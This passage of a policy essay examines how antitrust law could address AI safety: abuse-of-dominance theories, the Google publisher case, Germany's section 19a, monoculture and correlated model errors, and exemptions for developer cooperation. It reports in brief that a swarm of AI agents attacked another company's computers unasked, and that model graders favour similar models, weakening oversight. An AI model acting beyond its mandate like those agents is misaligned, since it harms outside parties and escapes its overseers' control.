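If Alder is dominant, the cartel office next has to show that Alder broke some other law. Training on conversations without valid consent would violate the GDPR, as Facebook's terms did. German civil law on standard contracts might invalidate the liability clause, and the Federal Court of Justice has accepted that a dominant company's use of invalid terms can be an abuse. It is less clear whether the agent's permissions break any law. The AI Act requires Alder to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, so hiding a known danger from them could be a breach. A risky default setting that Alder explains properly might not be. The missing cyberattack tests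 would violate the act's rules on systemic risk, but those rules mainly protect the public, whereas the cartel office relied on the GDPR because it protects the weaker side of an unequal relationship.

The office then has to connect these breaches with Alder's market power. The Düsseldorf court wanted strict proof of causation in 2019, but it accepted a looser link when it referred the Facebook case to the EU Court. According to Brook and Eben, it reasoned that under effective competition Facebook would have been ill-advised to insist on terms that the GDPR forbids. Comparing contracts would be a useful test for Alder. Bargaining power probably explains the terms if a big bank can negotiate safer settings and a share of the liability while small firms can't, but probably not if a rival with 3% of the market uses the same terms. Software companies of all sizes disclaim liability, so bargaining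 power might not explain Alder's clause.

Alder may even have skipped the cyberattack tests because a competitor was about to release a better model, in which case more competition would have made things worse. Many Facebook users wanted less tracking, but there is no reason to expect most of Alder's customers to demand, or pay for, protection for strangers.

An exploitative abuse also requires an injured trading partner. Consumers whose conversations Alder uses would qualify, and so would software companies that accept its liability clause or lose files to its agent. The hospital from the earlier example would not, because Alder never imposed any terms on it. If an order made Alder's coding agent safer for customers, the hospital might benefit indirectly because attackers would find fewer security flaws in the software it buys, but the authority could not base its case on that benefit.

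Finally, the office needs an order that works. It could tell Alder to let people opt out of training, make the restrictive setting the default and drop the liability clause. Officials could check these changes by reading contracts and trying the product. But the remedy against Facebook was to give users a choice, and choice is the wrong remedy for misuse because an attacker would choose a model without safeguards. To protect the hospital, the office would have to become a safety regulator, ordering tests, deciding which results were acceptable and repeating the process when Alder changed the model.

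Another version of the theory does not require harm to customers. According to van de Waerdt's *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the cartel office also objected that illegal data collection gave Facebook an unfair advantage over competitors that obeyed the GDPR. Suppose the cyberattack tests take three months, and Alder launches immediately while its closest competitor waits to finish them. Alder then wins contracts because it broke the law, which injures the competitor. An authority that punished this exclusionary abuse would protect hospitals without having to calculate their losses.

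This seems the most promising way to address harms to outsiders, but it is narrow. The authority would have to show that the head start weakened competition, and a saving on test costs alone would not prove that. The case would be strongest if Alder had lied to the Commission about the tests, because AstraZeneca also gained its advantage by misleading officials.

### Google and the publishers

The closest real case is about content rather than safety. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google under Article 102. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may have used publishers' articles without appropriate payment for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and for AI Mode, a chatbot-like search tab. Publishers could not refuse without losing access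 to Google Search, which many rely on for readers. The investigation also covers YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google train AI models on them without payment, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on them.

Much like Facebook's users in 2019, the publishers have to accept an additional use of their material to keep a service they depend on. They supply Google rather than buy from it, but Article 102 covers unfair buying terms as well as unfair selling terms. The YouTube terms may be both exploitative, because creators receive nothing for the training, and exclusionary, because rivals can't use the videos.

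In June 2026, Google announced that publishers could keep their content out of its AI features without ranking lower in ordinary search results. The UK's competition authority had ordered it to offer such a choice on the same day. The Commission then asked publishers to say by 28 August whether they would use the opt-out, and their answers could decide the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

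Google's AI opt-out may not help publishers much. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that publishers who stay in let Google answer readers' questions without readers clicking through to their sites, while those who leave may disappear from the part of the page people see first. Meta's critics make a similar complaint about its consent screens. In both disputes the company offered a choice, and the argument shifted to whether anyone could realistically refuse its terms.

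French publishers have complained to two authorities. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported in August that daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority. According to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026), the press association behind the complaint wants the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews. The complaint may have little success under EU law, because once the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose their power to apply the EU competition rules to the same practices.

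On 29 October five other French trade groups announced a complaint to the Commission itself, with evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the groups have not published the complaint and that their statement gives no traffic figures, so it is hard to tell how much they have lost. The investigation was still open almost eleven months after it began, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.

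If the Commission wins, it will have shown that a dominant company can abuse its position through the terms on which it gathers material for AI. But Google's power over publishers comes from its search engine. A publisher that blocks a standalone AI developer keeps its place in Google's results, so the same theory would hardly work against OpenAI or Anthropic, even if they used the same articles.

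### Germany's shortcut

Section 19a of the German competition act, in force since January 2021, avoids some of the problems in the Alder example. The cartel office first declares that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", based on factors like its finances, data and position in related markets. The office can then prohibit certain practices, even in markets where the company is not yet dominant. The Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* lists two further advantages for the office. The company has to prove that its conduct was objectively justified, and appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which could save months or years.

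By September 2024 the office had designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. It chose Microsoft partly because of AI. Bundeskartellamt's *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) cites the Copilot assistant and Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI, whose models Microsoft can offer through its cloud and build into its own products. None of the five was a standalone AI developer. A standalone developer might be hard to designate because the section applies only to companies with significant business in multi-sided markets or networks, which connect different groups such as users and advertisers. An assistant that carries advertising could qualify, but selling access to a model looks more like ordinary trade.

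The office has already used the section on data. In October 2023 Google promised to let people refuse to have their data combined across more than 25 services, including Gmail and its Assistant. The rule in the Google case bans a designated company from making people accept such processing without sufficient choice, and Bundeskartellamt (2023) says that the Facebook case inspired it. The office could therefore attack Alder's training terms much more easily if Alder were designated, although the data processing would also have to hinder other companies or raise barriers to entry.

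Section 19a does not mention safety. The English text in Deceptive Design's *German Competition Act Section 19a* lists seven types of conduct, including favouring one's own products, blocking interoperability and demanding unnecessary data from business partners. The item most useful for safety bans giving other companies too little information about the "scope, quality or success" of a service. If Google or Microsoft hid a dangerous flaw from a company that builds on its models, the office could argue that the customer could not judge what it was buying. That reading is untested, and it would again protect the customer rather than the hospital.

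The office may become more active in this field. *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that AI's effect on competition and market power receives growing attention in the office's latest annual report. The office will also soon have to decide whether to renew Alphabet's designation, which dates from December 2021, because designations last five years from the date they become final.

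### Why the theory fails in the United States

American law does not recognize exploitative abuse, for reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Trinko* (2004). vLex's *Supreme Court Hangs Up On A Call To Use Antitrust Law* quotes the Court's view that lawful monopoly power, including the freedom to charge monopoly prices, "is an important element of the free-market system". The Court reasoned that the prospect of high profits encourages companies to take risks and develop better products, and that high prices attract competitors.

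The facts of *Trinko* also matter for AI. The telephone company Verizon had a legal duty to share its network with competitors. It failed to process their orders properly, and regulators fined it. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under section 2, basing its antitrust claim on the breach of that regulatory duty. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim. According to the syllabus of *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*, antitrust could add only "slight benefits" because regulators had already acted. The alleged violations were technical and very numerous, which made them hard for antitrust courts to judge, and mistaken findings could discourage legitimate competition.

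A claim that Alder had tested its model inadequately would face the same difficulties. Unlike the telephone regulators, AI safety regulators usually are not supposed to protect competition, so an American court might give their involvement less weight. The court would still ask how Alder's conduct had excluded a competitor.

American lawyers can challenge some unsafe conduct under antitrust law by treating privacy and safety as aspects of quality. Suppose Alder buys the only competitor with a more secure model and then cuts its own security budget. The worse security harms consumers, and a court can count it against the merger as it would a higher price. The same reasoning applies if Alder instead shuts that competitor out through exclusive contracts with cloud companies.

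But worse quality is not itself an antitrust offence, though it helps to prove the harm from an illegal merger, agreement or exclusion. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that antitrust draws "no meaningful distinction between price and nonprice components of a transaction". Plaintiffs can cite this to show that quality counts, but so can a lawful monopolist in its own defence, because if it may charge as much as it likes, it may presumably also offer poor privacy or weak security. An official who objected only to Alder's terms would do better to use consumer protection law, which does not require a monopoly.

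### Does the AI Act make the theory redundant?

The obvious objection is that Europe already has an AI safety law with its own penalties. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, without proving dominance or harm to competition. If Alder skips the tests that the act requires, the Commission could simply find a breach of the act, whereas an abuse case would add years of argument about market definition. The developer might also face two penalties for the same conduct. EU law sometimes allows this if the two laws have different aims and the authorities coordinate, but the double penalty would give the developer another ground for appeal.

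One reply is that competition authorities have stronger remedies. They can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, though fines are often far below that maximum. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, under the Digital Markets Act for its treatment of rivals in search (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

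The cartel office can also take away the profit a company makes from an abuse. In February 2026 it used this reformed power for the first time, ordering Amazon to give up about €59 million and to stop certain controls on the prices of independent sellers (A&O Shearman's *German competition authority deploys novel profit skimming power for the first time*). The decision rested on both section 19a and the ordinary rules on abuse (Jones Day's *German competition authority fines Amazon for allegedly influencing prices of third-party sellers*, 2026), and Amazon could appeal it.

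One advantage of this remedy in safety cases is that the office would not need to estimate the losses of hospitals and other outsiders. If a safeguard costs €10 million a year and Alder leaves it out, the office could try to recover the €10 million that Alder saved. But recovery alone would not deter Alder. If the office catches one such omission in four, Alder saves €10 million each time and expects to repay only €2.5 million, so the office would also need to impose a substantial fine to change Alder's decision.

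The other reply is that competition officials have long experience of searching offices, reading internal emails and questioning a company's customers and rivals. Those skills would help if Alder had hidden test results or forced unfair terms on small firms, but they would help much less in a dispute over whether Alder had tested its model well enough, which requires people who can test models themselves. An abuse case is worth the extra years mainly when a developer has deceived or exploited the people it deals with. The AI Act is the more direct tool for dealing with inadequate testing.

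## View two: concentration is the danger, so reduce it

People who hold the second view worry about how many others depend on each AI company, even when the company breaks no rule. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two American law professors, give the fullest version of this argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They think antitrust cases are useful but too slow and too narrow to be enough on their own. They want governments to shape the industry in advance, with the kind of rules that once applied to railroads and telephone networks.

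### The antimonopoly case

The first argument for reducing concentration is that it makes the AI industry fragile. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and in 2024 Samsung was the only other company that could make chips with similarly small components. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest chips and charges up to $200 million for each. A war or a pandemic that closed one factory could hold up much of the industry. Cloud computing has a similar weakness. A cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake could shut down dozens of AI applications for days, and their owners could not easily restart them with another provider, because the providers' systems are incompatible.

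Narechania and Sitaraman call the owners of cloud infrastructure "mission-critical" to the American government and military. A company that important is hard to discipline. Suppose a regulator wants a dangerous model withdrawn for a month. Hospitals could probably cope if only one in twenty used it. But if most hospitals use it, withdrawing it might hurt more patients than leaving it in place, and the developer can count on the regulator to hesitate.

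Large companies can also lobby against safety rules before legislators pass them. Narechania and Sitaraman want early action because of the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about it, and by the time they know enough, the industry is too entrenched to regulate. Stucke and Ezrachi report that many competition officials have privately admitted to missing the market dynamics that made Google, Meta and the other big technology companies dominant.

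Reducing concentration might not reduce lobbying. Small companies can lobby through trade associations, which also have outsized influence, according to research that Narechania and Sitaraman cite. Large developers also don't always oppose regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for it in 2023, although a company can support regulation in general and still fight the expensive parts.

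The last argument for reducing concentration is that it would give buyers more choice. If a police force finds that its facial recognition software is biased, it may have no other supplier to turn to, because the current one also controls the data and computing power that a competitor would need. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) warn in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* that weaker competition would leave consumers with fewer products that put privacy and safety first. This argument is about the quality of what buyers get, so it extends to people other than the buyers only where buyers happen to want what those people need. Narechania and Sitaraman do not promise that competition will cure bias or discrimination.

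### One flaw, thousands of companies

Researchers call it a monoculture when many organisations rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire field planted with a single crop.

Suppose 10,000 companies use AI to write the code that checks passwords, and each model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that lets attackers skip the check in all the code it writes. If all the companies use one model, there is a 10% chance that all 10,000 are vulnerable and a 90% chance that none is. If they instead split equally among ten models whose flaws are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are vulnerable falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least 1,000 are vulnerable rises from 10% to 65%.

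The average number of vulnerable companies is 1,000 in both cases, but diversity makes total failure much less likely. This matters when damage grows faster than the number of victims. If one hospital in ten loses its computers, ambulances can go to the other nine.

A monoculture is also easier to inspect and repair, because there is only one system. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this point about hiring, where a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though they accept that several different algorithms together hold more information than one of the same quality. In the password example, a single developer could correct the habit for everyone with one update, whereas ten developers would each have to find their own mistakes. But the update would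 not repair code that the 10,000 companies had already installed.

### Do rival models fail together?

The arithmetic above assumed that the ten models' flaws were independent. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, splitting the market among more developers achieves less.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this. It compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, counting only the questions both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

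The effect of sharing a developer differed between the two leaderboards. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the larger one, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer nearly 7, and a shared underlying architecture nearly 8. So using different developers has some benefit, but that benefit may shrink as all developers' models become more accurate.

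*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers then had 9 models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One grader, from the Qwen family, judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. If a company uses one model to check another's work, buying the checker from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will notice the mistakes.

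AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures don't establish near-total monoculture, because well-informed human forecasters would also miss the same surprises. Some of the models may also have seen the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can agree because some questions are hard for everyone, so the amount of monoculture a researcher finds depends on how much agreement they consider normal. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at shared failures, but models can still agree there because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

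Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out what correlation does to the benefit of adding models. They asked seven models to trade in 64 invented market situations and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained varied from model to model. If it has variance σ² for each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average of N models is

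$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second, the floor, stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. By this formula, eight models would bring the variance down to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 for eight independent models.

Ross and colleagues found that more capable pairs of models had more correlated failures, and that sharing a provider made no significant difference. They conclude that adding providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. That conclusion is too strong, because a sample of 21 pairs drawn from seven models could easily miss the modest effect Kim and colleagues found.

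They also simulated whole markets. AI traders normally kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. But when every AI trader read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. This shows how much harm shared misinformation can do in a simple simulated market, but not whether a mixture of models would have helped, because all the AI traders in each market used the same model.

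These studies weaken the antimonopoly case for errors of judgment, because rival models seem to share many blind spots. The case still holds for failures confined to one company, such as a flooded data center or a botched update. A hospital that can use models from two developers, hosted on separate clouds, can keep working when one model goes down, even if both would misread the same X-ray.

### What each remedy could reach

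Most of the remedies would be hard to impose under ordinary antitrust law, at least in the United States. In *linkLine*, AT&T charged rival internet providers a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with those rivals, so it had no duty to offer them good terms. A cloud company could use the same reasoning to justify charging competing model developers more than it charges its own AI division. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore turn to the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which sets rules before any abuse happens.

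Merger review can preserve alternative suppliers. If the second-largest developer buys the third-largest, customers lose one of the places they could go if the largest fails, and they may lose the developer with the best security. But blocking a merger can't create new suppliers where there are already too few.

Separating cloud computing from model development would go further. Narechania and Sitaraman cite as a precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A similar rule for AI would force Google to choose between renting out computing power and training Gemini. A cloud company with no model of its own would have less to lose from suspending a developer's dangerous model, although it would still lose the developer's rent. The rule would do nothing about outages, because the number of cloud providers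 would stay the same.

A duty to serve all customers on equal terms mainly helps by giving buyers more choice. Suppose a small developer has a more secure coding model but pays twice as much for computing as its cloud supplier's own AI division. Equal prices would let it compete for customers who care about security. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the duty to chips too, at least while chips are scarce. The duty is harder to enforce than separation, because officials have to keep checking prices and service, and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

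Interoperability, which means one company's systems work with another's, is the best remedy for fragility. Narechania and Sitaraman compare it to the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change provider. If models shared a common interface, a hospital could prepare a second model and switch to it during an outage. A regulator could also suspend a dangerous model with less fear of the consequences, so interoperability is the most useful remedy against companies that have become too important to fail. The hospital would still need to test the second model, and a flaw in the common interface would affect everyone who uses it.

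One of their interoperability proposals, requiring competitors to use federated learning, could make monoculture worse. In federated learning, many organisations train one shared model while keeping their data on their own computers. The requirement would stop the largest company from using its customers' data to pull ahead, but every participant would then depend on the same model.

### Partnerships that are not quite mergers

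Big technology companies have often invested in AI developers instead of buying them. Von Thun and Hanley report that by 2024, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had put $6 billion into Anthropic. Von Thun and Hanley want authorities to cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition.

Authorities have mostly studied these deals. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The report described terms that required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. It warned that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive information and make it harder for developers to switch providers, but it did not order any changes to the contracts.

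In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it had no power to open a formal merger investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the authority found that this had not since grown into control, so there was no new merger to review. The decision shows that a company can become closely tied to a developer without triggering the main law on concentration. American officials, who were applying the 2023 merger guidelines to AI deals by January 2026, would count a weaker safety team against a deal only if it made the product worse for buyers.

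### Is there a monopoly to break?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the antimonopoly writers have misread the market for general-purpose models. A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Narechania argued that AI might be one because training a model is expensive and answering each question is cheap. Popular models also collect more user data, which could make them better and attract more users.

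Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the revenue they make possible. They use rough figures of $1 billion for training a model and $5 billion for running it, against more than $10 billion in revenue. Developers behind the leader can also catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a $100 million model would cost about $12.5 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research.

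Goldstein and Salib argue that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on data from a large number of users. They also argue that some market power may be useful, because companies invest more in new models if they can profit from a temporary lead. They agree that AI could help terrorists or escape human control, and they want governments to regulate those risks, but they don't think antimonopoly rules are the right tool.

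The essay makes a strong case that no developer can raise prices for long. But it deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, which Goldstein and Salib agree look more concentrated, and much of Narechania and Sitaraman's argument about fragility concerns those layers. A low-cost follower still needs chips and data centers. Customers can also depend on a developer that has no pricing power. A hospital that could switch suppliers within three months is protected against a price rise, but not against a sudden outage. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a serious flaw in it would affect many people however much competition it faced.

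Competition wouldn't necessarily remove political power either. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. They say these companies would lack monopoly power but still be "immensely powerful."

### The security cost of spreading access

The other main objection is that break-ups and forced access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands. With ten suppliers, customers lose service completely only if all ten fail, but a thief needs to steal a dangerous model from only one of the companies that hold it. If each company has a 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 5% with one company and 40% with ten. Smaller companies may also have less money for security, and having more of them could intensify the race to release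 models.

Equal access creates a second problem, because a supplier that must serve everyone may find it harder to turn away a suspicious customer. Narechania and Sitaraman propose that most platforms should be "open to all comers". In the same article, they suggest making cloud and model companies liable for what their customers do, so that the companies screen customers, or requiring users to have a licence. They acknowledge that such checks could make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

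These two proposals are compatible if equal access means that the same published rules apply to everyone. A cloud company could require identity checks from every customer who wants large amounts of computing power, including its own AI division. Borderline cases would still be difficult, because a customer that fails the check could complain of discrimination, and a cloud company worried about penalties might accept it anyway.

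The theft argument also applies to some remedies much more than others. Separating Google's cloud from its AI division need not create another copy of Gemini. If a developer has to offer equal access to a model through an online interface, customers can send it questions without receiving a copy, and the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. The danger is greatest if a government forces a developer to give competitors the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer cannot take them back. For older models, even sharing the weights might add little risk, since Goldstein and Salib observe that free models tend to match the leaders' abilities within about six months. But those six months may be when hospitals and software companies most need time to repair the flaws that the newest models can find.

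## View three: let rival developers cooperate on safety

Supporters of the third view think the race between AI developers is the main danger and that antitrust law makes it worse by discouraging agreements that could slow it. They want Congress or the antitrust agencies to let developers warn each other about dangers. Some would also let developers agree to delay risky models.

### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

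Alder, the invented developer from the discussion of abuse, has an equally large rival called Birch. Each has a new model and could spend three months testing it before release. The two companies will earn $500 million each if they release at the same time, but if only one skips the tests, it will earn $700 million and the other $300 million. Each untested release also brings a risk of an accident that would turn customers and politicians against the whole industry, at an expected cost of $75 million to each company.

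If both test, each makes $500 million. If only Alder skips the tests, it makes 700 − 75 = $625 million, and Birch makes 300 − 75 = $225 million. If both skip them, each makes 500 − 150 = $350 million. Each company therefore makes more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them, and each makes $150 million less than if both had tested. A binding agreement to test would solve their problem, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to delay their products.

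Amanda Askell and colleagues described AI safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All developers would gain if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. People inside the industry describe the same pressure. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even a responsible developer has to speed up, because others can cut corners to catch up.

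The example also shows that an agreement might do little for outsiders. The $75 million includes only the developers' own loss, not any loss to hospitals. If an accident cost hospitals $1 billion but did the developers no harm, Alder and Birch would make $500 million each whether both tested or neither did, so they would have no financial reason to agree to test. Cooperation can stop rivalry from pushing safety below the level that developers would choose together, but that level may still be too low for everyone else.

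### How the argument reached Washington

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) mainly examined how EU competition law would treat cooperation between AI developers. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) did the same for American law. Developers could test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, share computing power for safety work or agree on technical standards. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of this under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause is much riskier because it looks like an output restriction, which courts usually treat as illegal per se.

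In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems more reliable.

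His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei called some of the coordination in the second step "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) describes this as a request for an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together.

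Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call to slow down, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their public support did not oblige any of them to slow down.

### Does antitrust really deter cooperation?

Developers have complained about legal uncertainty for years. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports similar appeals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their own lawyers' worries are a central reason the companies do not cooperate more.

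The most specific evidence concerns distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. This is a safety problem because a model trained this way may lack the original's safeguards. If the lab then releases the weights, nobody can cut off a user who uses the model to attack a hospital.

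A lab that distills American models by spreading its questions across three developers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The developers could catch it more easily if they compared account details and network addresses. The Frontier Model Forum is a safety body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But its head, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made the members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security reports him saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months.

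Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who want an exemption. Meserole speaks for six companies that could use one. The Just Security article discloses that its writers had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep developers from cooperating.

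Even so, the testimony about distillation is more convincing than a general complaint. Distillation takes business from these companies, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight it together, and fear of antitrust law plausibly explains why they have not. The same reasoning does not apply to joint delays, because developers have strong commercial reasons not to slow down. The absence of a pause agreement is therefore weak evidence that antitrust law prevents one.

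Fear of antitrust law has not stopped all cooperation. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, and that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the companies left out unreleased models. A desire to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

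### What developers can already do

The antitrust agencies could say how they read the law, as the Justice Department and the FTC did for all industries in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead explains that the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a genuinely useful joint project. They also set up "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. Neither zone would have helped frontier developers much, because a safety project that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave few comparable efforts outside it.

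The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and the research organisation RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged them to cover AI security. New guidance would reassure companies about the agencies' own plans, but customers and state governments could still sue, and the next administration could change the guidance.

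Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, according to Just Security. They might therefore suit a long-term testing programme, but not an urgent warning that a newly discovered trick makes several companies' models write malware.

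The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers firmer protection by guaranteeing that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of the venture and later lose a case pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Joint tests of AI models would probably qualify. However, the guarantee applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, which does not fit two researchers who need to share findings the same day. The act also excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or supply their products, so it probably would not protect an agreement to pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

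### The cybersecurity precedent

Congress has already exempted some sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their finding is better evidence that antitrust deters cooperation than the AI companies' complaints are, because the agencies enforce the law and had no product to protect.

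The statement left companies exposed to private and state lawsuits, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, such as the network address an attack comes from, and help each other stop one without violating antitrust law. Just Security concedes that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but argues that it made the law far clearer. The sponsors of the new AI bill also say the 2015 act has worked for a decade. They give no figures on how much more companies shared after it passed, which would be the best test of whether an exemption changes behaviour.

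Felstead thinks the 2015 act may already protect some exchanges of AI safety research. A developer's lawyer would have to argue that a model's dangerous behaviour is a cybersecurity threat, which is plausible for malware but much less so for advice on making a biological virus.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105, would extend the idea to AI. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House. It covers six risks:

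- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils, develops or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- People substantially lose the ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
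- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- A model is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

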